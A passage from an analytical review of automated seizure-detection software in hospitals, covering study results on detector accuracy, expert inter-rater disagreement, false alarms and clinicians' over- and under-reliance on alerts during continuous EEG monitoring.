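The experts had reason to be sceptical, because the researchers had deliberately set the program to be sensitive and had warned them that it might produce many false alarms. For one patient, it marked six real seizures and 99 false ones. The majority of the experts accepted none of the 105, although they had found one of the six seizures when they read the same recording without markers. Frankel and colleagues, two of whom worked for the company that makes the sensors, suggest that so many false markers led the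 experts to disbelieve all of them.

This is under-reliance, and it means a program that detects more seizures than the experts can still fail to help them. The study also gives a little direct evidence of how experts respond to wrong EEG output. In the three patients with the most false alarms, the program placed 131 false markers, and a single expert accepted one of them. The experts strongly resisted commission errors, but they were reviewing recordings with no patient waiting, and they said they read each trace in full before checking the markers. A doctor who sees the alert first and cannot read the trace does not have the protection of an independent reading.

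The study could not test omission errors in the same way. The program missed three seizures, but none of the experts found those three in either reading, so the missing markers could not have caused the experts to miss them. In the mammography experiment, experienced readers missed more cancers when the program failed to mark them. That experiment could measure the effect because the readers found many of the same cancers unaided.

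### Higher averages, unknown errors

Two other studies found that software raised average accuracy, but did not report how people responded when its output was wrong. The more recent, *EpiScreen* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used a language model trained on hospital notes to make the same distinction between epileptic and functional seizures. Two residents (doctors in specialist training) and two neurologists with more than ten years' experience assessed 300 notes. Each pair agreed on a joint diagnosis, with and without the model. With the model, they saw its diagnosis and the sentences that had most influenced it.

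With the model's help, the residents' accuracy rose from 79.3% to 88.0%, and the senior neurologists' from 81.7% to 89.3%. The model alone scored 81.0%, so both pairs did better with the model than they or the model did alone. The paper's advertised gain of up to 10.9% is relative to the residents' starting accuracy, and equals 8.7 percentage points.

The improvement mattered most for patients with functional seizures, who made up about 70 of the 300. The senior neurologists wrongly diagnosed epilepsy in 37 of them without the model and 19 with it. The model mainly helped the residents recognise epilepsy, which they missed in 36 patients without the model and 14 with it.

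Zhou and colleagues did not count how often the model misled readers, but their totals show that neither the pair of residents nor the pair of senior neurologists simply copied it. The model was wrong about 57 patients, and the residents who used it were wrong about 36. With only two possible diagnoses, the residents shared at most 36 of the model's 57 errors, so they avoided at least 21. The senior neurologists avoided at least 25.

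These limits still do not measure automation bias, because the totals do not show how many of the shared errors the doctors would have made without the model. Working in pairs may also have protected the doctors from this bias, since a resident tempted to accept the model's answer had to convince a colleague, which a doctor working alone at night does not have to do.

An older study came closer to seizure monitoring because its participants read EEGs. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, tested eight people without expert training in EEG, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties. They classified 100 short EEG samples from intensive care as seizure, one of four kinds of repetitive pattern from the grey zone, or "other". They did this once with the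 program and once without, two weeks apart. Xi and Shroff (2024), in *Artificial intelligence may improve the accuracy of physicians' electroencephalogram interpretations*, summarise the version that appeared in *NEJM AI*.

The researchers designed the program, ProtoPMed-EEG, so that users could see how it reached its answer. It compares each new sample with 45 stored examples and classifies it by its resemblance to them. During the test, participants saw a similar stored example beside each new sample, and the probability the program gave each category.

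Average accuracy rose from 47% without the program to 71% with it, and all eight participants improved, by between 11 and 39 points. Some of the gain may be due to practice, since the five who used the program in the second session gained an average of 27 points, while the three who used it in the first gained 20. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance, and the program clearly helped both groups. Participants also took longer over each decision with the program (32 seconds) than without it (25 seconds), so they were not just accepting its answers to save time.

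Nobody can tell from these results what happened when the program was wrong, because Barnett and colleagues broke down the participants' mistakes by type of EEG pattern, not by whether the program had made the same mistake. Participants agreed with one another 62% of the time when they used the program, up from 47%, but they may have been learning to recognise the patterns or all following the same advice.

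The choice of samples also limits how far the study's results apply to hospitals. To be sure of the right answer, the researchers picked samples on which experts largely agreed. This left out many of the ambiguous traces that software and people are most likely to misread. The researchers also did not test a version of the program that gave its answer without the stored example, so the gain does not show that explanations help people reject bad advice. There is reason to doubt that they do, because visual explanations failed to remove the harm from biased recommendations in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

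### Alarms beside the cot

Newborns are a good population for testing seizure software because their seizures are hard to see. *Electrographic monitoring for seizure detection in the neonatal unit* (Ryan and Malhotra, 2024) describes a study of 526 seizures. Only 34% produced visible signs on video, and experienced staff recognised 9% by watching the baby.

*A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition* (Pavel, Rennie and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of a detector called ANSeR in eight intensive care units in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The researchers randomly assigned 264 babies to continuous EEG with or without the detector and analysed 258. In the detector group, a laptop beside the cot displayed the probability of a seizure and sounded an alarm when the probability passed 0.5. Staff could see the EEG in both groups, and each hour they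 noted whether they had recognised a seizure. Two experts later reviewed every recording without knowing which group the baby was in.

The primary outcomes were how accurately staff identified which babies had seizures and in which hours. The secondary outcomes were the amount of seizure activity and inappropriate antiseizure treatment, meaning drugs given when the experts had found no seizure in that hour or the one before.

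| Outcome | With ANSeR | Without ANSeR |
|---|---|---|
| Babies with seizures whom staff identified | 26 of 32 (81.3%) | 34 of 38 (89.5%) |
| Babies without seizures whom staff correctly judged seizure-free | 81 of 96 (84.4%) | 82 of 92 (89.1%) |
| Seizure hours that staff identified | 177 of 268 (66.0%) | 177 of 391 (45.3%) |
| Marked hours that contained no confirmed seizure | 97 of 247 (39.3%) | 80 of 214 (37.4%) |
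| Median total seizure activity per baby with seizures | 32.3 minutes | 46.8 minutes |
| Babies with seizures given an inappropriate drug | 12 of 32 (37.5%) | 12 of 38 (31.6%) |
| Babies without seizures given an inappropriate drug | 10 of 96 (10.4%) | 4 of 92 (4.3%) |

Only the difference in seizure hours identified was statistically significant. It was 21 percentage points, which would be a large gain, though below the researchers' target of 25. ANSeR did not help staff identify which babies had any seizures, perhaps because these units were already experienced with EEG.

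The result for seizure hours may partly reflect better record-keeping. Staff counted as having identified a seizure if they ticked the hourly form or gave a drug within that hour or the next. An alarm might have reminded a busy nurse to tick the form for a seizure they would have noticed anyway, and the researchers acknowledge that a missing tick did not always mean a missed seizure. Because staff knew which babies had the detector, the trial cannot separate better recognition of seizures from better record-keeping.

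The benefit appeared larger at weekends, when staff identified 73% of seizure hours with ANSeR and 37% without it. On weekdays the figures were 64% and 47%. Pavel and colleagues suggest that the units had more EEG expertise available during the week. They chose this comparison after the trial, and only 23 babies contributed seizure hours at weekends, so the finding needs further testing. The benefit was about the same at night as during the day.

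Nurses and doctors in the ANSeR group marked hours wrongly at nearly the same rate as those in the other group, which suggests that they did not believe most false alarms. But the researchers had set the alarm threshold high to keep false alarms rare, so staff had few chances to be misled. More babies without seizures received inappropriate drugs in the ANSeR group, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.3 to 13.5 percentage points. The difference could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if a few false alarms had led to treatment. The trial therefore provides weaker evidence of safety for babies without seizures than for those with them.

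Staff in the ANSeR group failed to identify six babies with seizures. The detector raised no alarm for two of them, so these could be omission errors, but staff without the detector also missed four babies with seizures. The detector correctly raised an alarm for the other four babies in the ANSeR group, and staff still recorded no seizure. Pavel and colleagues think these seizures were too short to notice.

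Ryan and Malhotra write that software combined with clinical input does better than software alone. The ANSeR trial cannot confirm this because it had no software-only group. It compared staff with the detector to staff without it, which is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to install one.

### The missing comparison

The 2024 narrative review *Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns* counted ANSeR as the only multicentre randomised trial of automated seizure detection in newborns. ANSeR tested the people and the setting that matter most for automation bias, but it measured their average performance rather than their responses to wrong advice. Kerr and colleagues measured those responses, but in readers of written histories. None of the five experiments tested how bedside staff respond to a wrong seizure alert, or a falsely reassuring display, for an adult in intensive care.

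The central question about seizure monitoring therefore has no direct answer. Kahlon and colleagues consider supervised decision support the strongest case for bringing AI into EEG reading soon, but its safety depends on how often the supervisor notices an error. The experiments suggest that experts who read the whole trace first will probably reject most false alerts, and that people with little expertise will probably benefit on average while following some wrong advice. The best evidence about nurses or emergency doctors looking at a green display still comes from other fields.

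Researchers could measure omission errors in live monitoring without deceiving anyone. In a trial like ANSeR, they could later run the detector on stored recordings of the babies monitored without it, to find the seizure hours in which it would have given no alert. They could then compare the share of those hours that staff recognised with the share they recognised in the detector group when the detector gave no alert. Because babies were assigned to the groups at random, a lower share in the detector group would be good evidence that the lack of an alert had made staff less watchful.

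There should be enough hours with missed seizures to study, because in an earlier test at the threshold used in the trial, ANSeR detected only about 53% of individual seizures. False alarms could be studied in the same way, by comparing how often staff gave drugs after a false alarm with how often they did so at moments when the detector would have raised one. Both comparisons would use mistakes the software makes anyway, so no patient would be exposed to a planted error.

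## How accurate seizure detectors and expert readers are

How much harm deferring to software can do, and how much of it an expert can prevent, depends on how accurate the software and the expert are. In the most detailed comparison, the 2026 study by Alsherbini and colleagues, specialists and version 7 of Clarity assessed the same 604 point-of-care recordings.

### Seven experts and one detector

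Three American hospital systems each supplied recordings made over two to four months in emergency departments, intensive care units and ordinary wards. The median recording lasted 3.1 hours. Five specialists read all 604 recordings, and two more read 382 of them. Without seeing clinical information or software output, they marked every seizure and stated whether the recording met the criteria for electrographic status epilepticus. The researchers counted Clarity as detecting status if either its 90% alert or its parallel status monitor was positive.

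A majority of readers found status in eight recordings, lesser seizures in 14 and seizure-like patterns in 40. In 29 recordings no label had a clear majority, and the researchers treated these as negative for status. At least five of the 15 authors work for Ceribell, which also owns the experts' reviews.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recordings called status | Of these, majority agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
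| Clarity, version 7 | 87.5% | 93.9% | 43 | 7 |
| Reader 1 | 75% | 99.0% | 12 | 6 |
| Reader 2 | 12.5% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Reader 3 (382 recordings) | 40% | 98.9% | 6 | 2 |
| Reader 4 | 100% | 86.1% | 91 | 8 |
| Reader 5 | 75% | 99.3% | 10 | 6 |
| Reader 6 | 87.5% | 98.3% | 17 | 7 |
| Reader 7 (382 recordings) | 80% | 99.5% | 6 | 4 |

The readers' counts in the last two columns were calculated from their percentages, so they may be off by about one. Reader 2 found status in one patient and Reader 4 found it in about 91, although both had specialist training and looked at the same 604 traces. Every reader except Reader 4 was more specific than Clarity but no more sensitive.

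These figures overstate the readers' accuracy, because each reader's own vote helped to form the majority. When the researchers excluded the vote of the reader they were scoring, median sensitivity was 60% for the readers and 100% for Clarity. Median specificity was 98.7% for the readers and 93.5% for Clarity.

### Why the panel changes the number of cases

Leaving out a reader also changed how many patients the majority judged to have status epilepticus. The number was still eight without Reader 2, but it was three without Reader 4. A majority takes three votes whether four or five readers vote. Removing a reader who often votes "yes" therefore turns some three-to-two majorities into ties, and those patients no longer count as true cases.

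The same mechanism explains why the count ranged from 4 to 18 across the possible panels of three, which the researchers drew from the five readers who had read everything. Two votes out of three decide each recording. Reader 2 almost always votes "no", so a panel that includes Reader 2 usually needs a "yes" from both other members. Reader 4 often votes "yes", so a panel that includes Reader 4 often needs only one more. Both panels apply the rule correctly, but they reach different counts because their members have different thresholds for status.

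All readers agreed on only one of the eight cases, and only four cases had more than 60% of the votes. The other four had the narrowest possible majority, three of five or four of seven, and each would have been lost if one reader in that majority had voted differently. Clarity detected seven of the eight, a sensitivity of 87.5%. This sensitivity depends on the panel, but Clarity's specificity hardly does, because moving ten patients in or out of a group of almost 600 makes little difference.

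### What an alert is worth, and what its absence is worth

In the full panel's figures, as in Kamousi's recordings, most alerts were wrong because status was rare. Of 604 patients, 8 had status. A sensitivity of 87.5% means Clarity detected 7 of them and missed 1. A specificity of 93.9% means it gave false alerts for about 36 of the other 596 patients. So 7 of 43 alerts were correct, or 16%. Clarity gave no alert in the other 561 recordings, and 560 of those patients, or 99.8%, did not have status.

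The second figure is high mostly because the condition is rare, as it was in the hospital that Shivamurthy and colleagues studied. A detector that missed four of the eight cases would still have been right in 560 of the 564 recordings where it gave no alert, or 99.3%.

With this sensitivity and specificity, an alert multiplies a patient's odds of status epilepticus by about 14, and the absence of an alert divides them by about 7.5. The patient's risk after the result therefore depends on their risk before it.

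| Risk of status before monitoring | Share of alerts that are right | Risk of status after no alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (the 604 patients) | 16% | 0.2%, or 1 in 561 |
| 10% | 61% | 1.5%, or 1 in 69 |
| 30% | 86% | 5.4%, or 1 in 19 |

The 70-year-old man who has not woken since his convulsion belongs nearer the bottom of this table than the top. Kamousi and colleagues estimate that about 30% of critical care patients with altered mental status have seizures. Not all of those seizures amount to status epilepticus, so his risk is probably below 30%, but it is certainly above 1.3%. If it were 30%, a green display would still leave him a 1 in 19 chance of being in status epilepticus, and few doctors would decide at that risk that they didn't need the neurologist. An alert would deserve much more trust in him than in the average patient.

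His risk may be higher than 1 in 19. Seven detections out of eight are statistically compatible with a true sensitivity from about 47% to almost 100%. If sensitivity were 50%, his risk after a green display would be about 19%. The calculation also assumes that the detector works equally well in the sickest patients. The missed seizures in cardiac-arrest survivors at Kent Hospital are a reason to doubt that.

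Alsherbini and colleagues object to calling the 36 unconfirmed alerts false. They report that three came from recordings with short seizures, 17 from recordings with seizure-like patterns, 13 from recordings with significant slowing, and only two from recordings without any supporting abnormality. They conclude that nearly all the alerts pointed to patients who needed a neurologist's attention.

This is persuasive for the short seizures and the seizure-like patterns, but much less so for slowing, which is common in very ill people and is no reason to give an antiseizure drug. With the 20 short seizures and seizure-like patterns added to the seven confirmed cases, 27 of 43 alerts (63%) marked something on the seizure spectrum.

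### A hospital without a neurologist

The 2025 study by Sheikh and colleagues at Virginia Commonwealth University had no company funding and tested the software at a community hospital, the setting with the fewest expert readers. Two clinical neurophysiologists in Richmond read all 83 recordings. Six patients had seizures, and three of them had status epilepticus.

At the 90% threshold, specificity was 97%. Large, slow background waves caused the only two or three false alerts. Blinking, chewing and faulty electrode contact pushed the displayed burden to between 20% and 90% in patients who were not having seizures. Specificity was lower at these lower thresholds. Such readings would not have prompted action under a protocol based only on the 90% alert, but a nurse who sees the display turn from green to yellow while the patient is eating might still respond.

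The 90% specificity was higher than in the 604 recordings, probably more because of the patients than the hospital. Nearly half of them were awake and in their usual mental state. Such patients chew and blink, but they seldom have the seizure-like patterns that set off most false status alerts in the very ill. Sheikh and colleagues think doctors ordered the test for too many low-risk patients, and they plan to change the electronic order form and teach the staff who use it. They draw no firm conclusion about sensitivity, and three cases would be too few to support one.

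### Clarity from version to version

Ceribell employees have published most of the evidence on Clarity's accuracy. Karunakaran, Gupta and colleagues (2024), all Ceribell employees, tested version 7 on 1,148 recordings in *Performance of Clarity, an Automated Seizure Detection Algorithm*. Ceribell also funded *Evaluating the Performance of Clarity AI Algorithm in Measuring Seizure Burden* (Parvizi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which reported on 1,340 recordings. A 2026 abstract by Parvizi and colleagues on the same number of recordings identifies the software as version 8. Josef Parvizi, a Stanford neurologist, disclosed that Ceribell paid him between $100,000 and $499,999 for advisory work and that he holds or has held its stock.

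Practical Neurology's *Rapid Response EEG Shows Class II Evidence for Reliably Detecting Status Epilepticus* (2025) summarises a study of consecutive recordings made with early software at Yale New Haven Hospital and two affiliated hospitals between November 2019 and February 2021. Luo and colleagues report that the study included 235 recordings.

| Software and study | Recordings | Status cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts that were right |
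|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, Kamousi and colleagues | 353 | 9 | 100% | 93% | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Early version, Yale hospitals | 235 | 7 | 43% | 97% | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Status monitor, FDA summary, 2023 | 350 | 10 | 100% | 94% | 10 of 31 (32%) |
| Version 7, Karunakaran and colleagues | 1,148 | 21 | 95% | 97% | 20 of 51 (39%) |
| Version 7, Alsherbini and colleagues | 604 | 8 | 87.5% | 93.9% | 7 of 43 (16%) |
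| Version 8, Parvizi and colleagues | 1,340 | 25 | 96% | 94.8% | 24 of 93 (26%) |

The Yale case counts are those that fit the published percentages and confidence intervals. That study stands out because the 90% alert detected only three of seven patients with status epilepticus (43%). Chance could explain much of the gap between this and Kamousi's 100%, since a true sensitivity of about 75% is compatible with both results.

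The definition of status may also matter. Kamousi and colleagues counted a seizure of about five minutes as status, which is almost exactly what the 90% alert measures. The current criteria also include repeated short seizures, which the 90% alert can miss. At a threshold of 10%, the software detected six of the seven Yale patients, which would be expected if some of them had broken-up seizures, but only 11% of readings above 10% came from patients in status. The article's headline word, "reliably", therefore applies to excluding status with the low threshold, but not to the alert that bedside staff hear.

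The table shows no steady improvement from one version to the next, but it could hardly show one, because the studies used different patients, panels and rules for what counted as an alert. Karunakaran and colleagues used only the 90% threshold, while Alsherbini's team also counted the hourly monitor, which can only add alerts. Some of the studies also seem to share data. The 1,340 recordings include a subset of 604 with five shared reviewers and the same agreement score that Alsherbini's team reported, so these are almost certainly the same recordings. The FDA's 350 patients came from six hospitals and numbered 353 before exclusions, so they probably overlap heavily with Kamousi's 353. The six rows therefore contain perhaps four independent tests, and no more than half of the alerts were right in any of them.

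A display of 0% is better evidence that a recording contains no seizures than the absence of an alert. Karunakaran and colleagues report that only three of the 778 recordings that version 7 displayed as 0% contained seizures. Two of the three seizures lasted a minute each and appeared in only four channels. But 94 of the 778 recordings, or 12%, contained highly epileptiform patterns, the seizure-like activity that many neurologists would want to follow up.

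Version 8 of the software gives more false positives when it is used to look for every seizure instead of only status epilepticus. When Parvizi and colleagues counted any seizure burden of 1% or more as positive, the software found 96.1% of recordings with seizures, but specificity fell to 74.0%. At that threshold, about 330 patients without a seizure would have had a positive result, compared with 73 patients with a seizure.

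### Other detectors

*Automatic detection of nonconvulsive status epilepticus*, a 2024 conference abstract, evaluated the program encevis in a Zeto headset that records from a full set of electrodes. Six neurologists annotated recordings from 81 acute care patients. The program's results matched theirs on 82.6% of the recordings that met the criteria for status epilepticus and 91.4% of those that did not.

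Both figures are a little below Clarity's in the 604 recordings, yet encevis's alerts were right far more often. The percentages fit 23 patients with status, of whom the program found 19, and 58 without, of whom it wrongly flagged five. That makes 19 of 24 alerts correct, or 79%, compared with Clarity's 16%. The share is higher because more than a quarter of the 81 patients had status, compared with one in 76 in Clarity's test set. A hospital therefore can't use the share of correct alerts in these two studies to tell which product is better.

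Detectors tend to score lower when they are tested independently on unseen patients. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (2025) describes a competition organised by Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, in which developers submitted finished programs without access to the test data. The organisers ran 28 of the programs on 4,360 hours of EEG from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy centre. Three neurophysiologists had marked 398 seizures in these recordings. Ceribell paid for the prizes but had no control over the contest.

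The winning program found 37% of each patient's seizures on average, and 29% of its detections were correct. It made 1.3 false detections a day. Other entries found more seizures but made many more false detections. One reached a sensitivity of 99% with 290 false detections a day, about one every five minutes. Nearly all the developers had reported far better results on data they chose themselves. In 15 of the 65 patients, none of the five best programs correctly detected a single seizure. The seizures that most programs missed were shorter, with a median of 48 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for those that most programs found.

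These results do not mean that Clarity's real sensitivity is 37%. The contest scored every individual seizure, including brief ones, in patients who moved about during days of monitoring. Clarity's studies assessed only whether a recording contained status at any point, which is easier to determine. Most contest entries were also research programs. Dan and colleagues cite an earlier test on comparable recordings in which commercial detectors found 68% to 81% of seizures, with more false alarms. The gap between developers' own figures and independent ones matters to hospitals because most of Clarity's figures come from its maker.

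Regulators have accepted detectors with a fairly high rate of false positives. According to a copy of the clearance file published by Innolitics, a newer Ceribell seizure detector had to agree with experts on at least 70% of seizures and produce no more than 0.446 false positives an hour, both with an allowance for statistical uncertainty. A detector at that limit would give one false positive about every two and a quarter hours for a single patient, or about every 13 minutes on a unit with ten patients.

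### How often experts agree with each other

EEG readers disagreed with each other before detection software existed, and they disagree even when the recording doesn't come from the ten-electrode headband. In *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns*, Jing, Ge and colleagues (2023) had 30 specialists from 18 institutions classify 50,697 ten-second segments from conventional hospital EEGs as seizure, one of four kinds of repetitive pattern, or "other". Two experts chose the same label 52% of the time. Correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

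Jing and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed because they used different thresholds, though their skill was similar. Nearly all the experts lay close to a single curve on which finding more seizures meant more false positives. A more skilled expert would have found more seizures without adding false positives. Readers 2 and 4 in Alsherbini's study look like the two ends of such a curve.

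Experts disagree about whole seizures too. In *Expert Agreement on Identification and Characterization of Electrographic Seizures* (Castellano, Jain and colleagues, 2023), 19 epileptologists reviewed 411 events that earlier expert readers had marked as seizures. About six or fewer of the 19 saw a seizure in half of the events, and at least 16 did in a quarter of them. More experienced readers were no closer to the consensus. Readers also disagree when they use formal criteria. In *Sensitivity and specificity of the Salzburg EEG criteria for nonconvulsive status epilepticus*, two raters applied the same written rules to 469 EEGs and scored 107 of them differently, most often because they disagreed over whether slow waves were rhythmic.

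Other studies find much better agreement. *Unveiling variability*, a systematic review, found kappas of 0.62 to 0.88 for seizure detection by experienced readers of the raw trace. *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists* (Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues, 2021) compared the two professions on 1,528 routine-length recordings and found 97% agreement on seizures and status epilepticus.

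The 97% needs the same caution as a detector's 99.8%, because when seizures are rare, two readers agree on most recordings merely by both answering "no". In Alsherbini's data, at least 80% of the readers agreed about status in 582 of the 604 recordings, but they agreed that it was absent in 580 of those and present in only two. Experts are dependable when the answer is "no", but software is already right about most of those patients. Experts are least dependable on the few recordings where a treatment decision depends on the answer.

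### How often experts agree with themselves

A single reader's opinion can also change between readings. Three of Castellano's epileptologists had already marked the original recordings, and their agreement with their own earlier readings had kappas of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.67. The sample is small, and the readers first saw the events in long recordings and later in short clips.

Results were better in a larger test with easier recordings. Yuan, Katyal and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-rater Reliability in EEG Interpretation by Experts*, gave 13 experts the same 100 EEGs twice, at least 60 days apart, without telling them the recordings were repeated. The experts agreed with themselves 90% of the time on whether a recording contained any epileptiform abnormality and 82% of the time on other abnormalities. None of the recordings came from intensive care. Confidence was a poor guide to consistency,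 as the experts who felt surest about recognising epileptiform discharges from one part of the brain agreed with themselves less often about those discharges.

Experts are also inconsistent when diagnosing epilepsy. In *Noise in the diagnosis of epilepsy by experts* (Nascimento, McLaren and colleagues, 2026), 20 epileptologists judged twice whether each of 50 patients had epilepsy, using a written history and, on request, a short EEG sample and scan findings. An expert's two diagnoses of the same patient differed 16% of the time, and diagnoses by two different experts differed 26% of the time. These figures limit how closely software can be expected to agree with an expert, because experts do not always agree with their own earlier judgements.

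### When the reference is a vote

A majority of experts can also be wrong. Nascimento and colleagues used 50 cases in which video-EEG or at least six months of follow-up had independently established the diagnosis. Their case-by-case results show that most of the experts' answers contradicted the diagnosis in 11 cases. In one of these, 90% of the answers were that a patient with epilepsy did not have it. If the researchers had used the majority vote as their reference standard, they would have recorded a strong consensus in that case and marked the few correct answers wrong. The researchers chose many of the cases because they were hard, so 11 in 50 is not the error rate of ordinary practice.

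A program trained on majority labels learns to predict how a panel would vote. If the panel misreads a pattern, the program will probably misread it too, and both will score well, while a program that read it correctly would be marked wrong. Parvizi's data on the 1,340 recordings suggest that some apparent false alerts are open to dispute. Six alerts came from recordings that the consensus called normal or merely slow, but in four of the six at least one expert had marked seizures that met the criteria for status.

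A standard from outside the trace would be better, and one exists for some questions. In *Utility of the IFCN criteria for identifying interictal epileptiform discharges by experts*, Yuan, Katyal and colleagues (2025) asked nine experts to judge 200 sharp waves. The correct answer came from the patient's attacks as recorded on video-EEG for half the waves, and from earlier experts' votes for the other half. The nine experts scored better and agreed more on the first half, partly because the researchers had deliberately filled the second half with waves on which earlier experts were divided. Still, the result shows that expert skill can be real and can be measured against something other than opinion. SCORE-AI's developers used the same kind of outside standard in their smallest test.

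For status epilepticus in a comatose patient, such a standard is hard to find. The patient has no habitual attacks to record, and recovery after a drug may have another cause. Alsherbini's team had only anonymous recordings and could not follow anyone up. Researchers can still report how a detector performs at different levels of agreement among readers, as that team did. In the 582 recordings on which at least 80% of readers agreed, Clarity detected both cases of status epilepticus and gave 28 false alerts, which are hard to attribute to disagreement among readers.

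Alsherbini and colleagues conclude that experts who disagree with the software should recognise that they may also be disagreeing with most of their colleagues. This is a fair general caution, but its value at the bedside depends heavily on whether the software has given an alert. The majority of experts rejected 36 of the 43 alerts, so an expert who doubts an alert will usually have colleagues' support. An expert who sees status where the software gave no alert is less likely to have that support, because the majority saw status in only one of 561 such recordings. But giving way in that case could leave a patient in status untreated, so the likely lack of support is a poor reason not to ask for a second reading.

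In a hospital at night, "expert judgement" means the judgement of the one reader on call, with their own threshold, rather than that of a panel. On these 604 recordings, Reader 2 would not have diagnosed status epilepticus in seven of the eight patients in whom the majority did, and Reader 4 would have diagnosed it in 83 in whom the majority did not. Either reader could have met a requirement that an expert confirm every alert, but patients would have received very different care depending on which one was on duty.

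## Over-reliance during hours of continuous monitoring

Most accuracy studies test one answer about one recording, but during a night of continuous monitoring, nobody has to decide at any particular moment. The software may give no alert for hours, and staff still act on the lack of alerts, for example when a nurse spends longer with another patient or a doctor begins to lower a sedative. The expert who could correct a mistake often sees the trace much later. According to *Patients Talk Back to Epilepsy Monitors in Real Time* (2026), a release from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), expert reviewers generally receive data from EEG devices only daily or over several days.

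A patient's seizure risk can change during monitoring. Akras, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial intelligence to optimize anti-seizure treatment and EEG-guided decisions*, describe a score called 2HELPS2B, which adds up points for a previous seizure and for warning signs in the first hour of EEG. A patient with no points has a predicted seizure risk of 5% and does not need continuous EEG. Two points mean a risk of 27% and three points 50%, and either score calls for at least 24 hours of monitoring. The score describes the patient during that first hour. If a bleed in the brain grows later or a sedative wears off, the risk may rise, but the burden display keeps the same colours and thresholds.

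During a night of continuous monitoring, staff can assume that no alarm means no seizure, yet also dismiss alarms too readily. The expert may review only the parts of the recording that the detector has marked.

### A night on a ten-patient unit

*Real world testing and cost-effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL-ASE)* (McWilliam, Viana and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 review of automated detectors in which the median sensitivity was 81.4% and the median false detection rate was 0.3 an hour. At those rates, a unit monitoring ten patients for 12 hours, or 120 hours of recording, would get 36 false alerts. If the patients had ten seizures between them, the software would detect about eight and miss two. Staff would get 44 alerts, or one every 16 minutes, and eight of them (18%) would be correct.

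The detectors in the review had false detection rates ranging from 0.08 to 5.38 an hour, which would give the unit between about 10 and about 646 false alerts that night.

Now suppose that each alert and each missed seizure falls in a different hour of recording. Only two of the remaining 76 hours without an alert then contain a seizure. A nurse who judged the detector by this night alone would conclude that alerts are usually wrong and that a quiet display is nearly always right. Both conclusions are correct, but they encourage the nurse to trust alerts too little and a quiet display too much. At 4am the nurse might silence the alert at bed three because the last five came from chewing and loose electrodes, and walk past bed seven because its line is green.

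A simple formula shows what each mistake costs. Let *s* be the share of seizures that the detector flags, *r* the share of correct alerts that staff answer in time, and *u* the share of unflagged seizures that staff find in some other way, such as by looking at the trace. The share of seizures that get a timely response is

*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *u*.

Alarm fatigue lowers *r*, and trust in a quiet display lowers *u*. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff early in the night answer 90% of correct alerts (*r*) and find half of the unflagged seizures (*u*). With a detector that flags 81% of seizures, they would respond to about eight seizures in ten. If *r* then fell to 50% and *u* to zero, they would respond to about four in ten. Alarm fatigue would account for about three of the four additional missed seizures, and trust in the quiet display for one. If the detector flagged only 40%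 of seizures, the same declines would make staff miss about three more seizures in ten through trust in the display and fewer than two more through alarm fatigue. A hospital therefore needs to know its detector's sensitivity to tell which problem is the greater concern.

### When a quiet display counts as clearance

A long quiet spell would be much more reassuring than a short one if each miss were independent of the others, since the detector would have had more chances to catch a seizure. A detector that misses 19% of seizures would then have only about a 1 in 770 chance of missing all of a patient's four seizures.

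But one patient's seizures tend to look alike, so a detector that misses one will probably miss the others. At Kent Hospital, the display showed a seizure burden of 0% throughout the recordings of four patients with repeated seizures. In the competition that Dan and colleagues organised, none of the five best programs correctly detected any seizures in 15 of the 65 patients. If a detector always caught either all of a patient's seizures or none, the patient with four seizures would have a 19% chance of getting no correct alert all night, the same as a patient with one.

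The ten seizures on the ten-patient unit would probably not be spread evenly among the patients. Akras and colleagues estimate that 20–30% of critically ill patients on continuous EEG have seizures, so all ten might come from two or three people. Both missed seizures could easily occur in the same patient. About 90% of seizures in this population have no visible signs, so a nurse at that bedside would have little besides the display to rely on.

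"No alert" can also mean different things depending on which threshold staff are watching. In July 2025, Stanford Hospital introduced a protocol that uses Clarity's seizure burden to inform decisions, particularly overnight. In *Bedside to Bytes*, Lau, Sumaquero and Graber (2025) give early results from 16 overnight recordings averaging more than five hours. They counted the software as positive when the burden rose above 3.33%, or more than one ten-second segment. By that measure, it missed no seizure that appeared in the final expert reading, and its specificity was 46%.

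These percentages fit three recordings with seizures, all detected, and 13 without, seven of which were false positives. The highest burden in any of the 16 was 77%, so the 90% alert could not have sounded for any of the three patients with seizures, and a nurse waiting for it would have had no reason to call anyone. If the nurse had instead called a doctor whenever the burden passed 3.33%, the calls would have covered about ten patients, three of whom had seizures.

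The Stanford result is encouraging for hospitals that want to use a very low burden to rule out seizures, but three patients are too few to rely on. A detector that misses one in three such patients would still find all three about 30% of the time.

### Reading only the marked stretches

An expert who arrives in the morning has 120 hours of recording to review. Reading the raw trace would take more than three hours at the rate Sharma and colleagues cite, 38 minutes per 24 hours of recording. It is therefore natural to start with what the software has marked, and tempting to review nothing else.

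*RAMSES* (2020) describes an application built for this purpose. It divides intensive care EEG into five-second segments, measures features of the signal in each, and classifies the segment as likely or unlikely to contain a seizure. A web page lists the patients, with a dot beside each name showing the most concerning prediction in a chosen period. The developers measured how many seizures remained after the system removed different shares of the recording, including 80%. On the ten-patient unit, an 80% reduction would leave the expert 24 hours of EEG to read instead of 120.

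However, the expert cannot catch a seizure in the discarded 96 hours. In the earlier formula for seizures that both software and reader miss, *d* was the share of recordings in which the reader accepts the display. With flagged-only review, *d* is 1 for every seizure the software misses, however skilled or careful the reader is. The expert can still reject false detections, as in the simulation by Alsherbini and colleagues.

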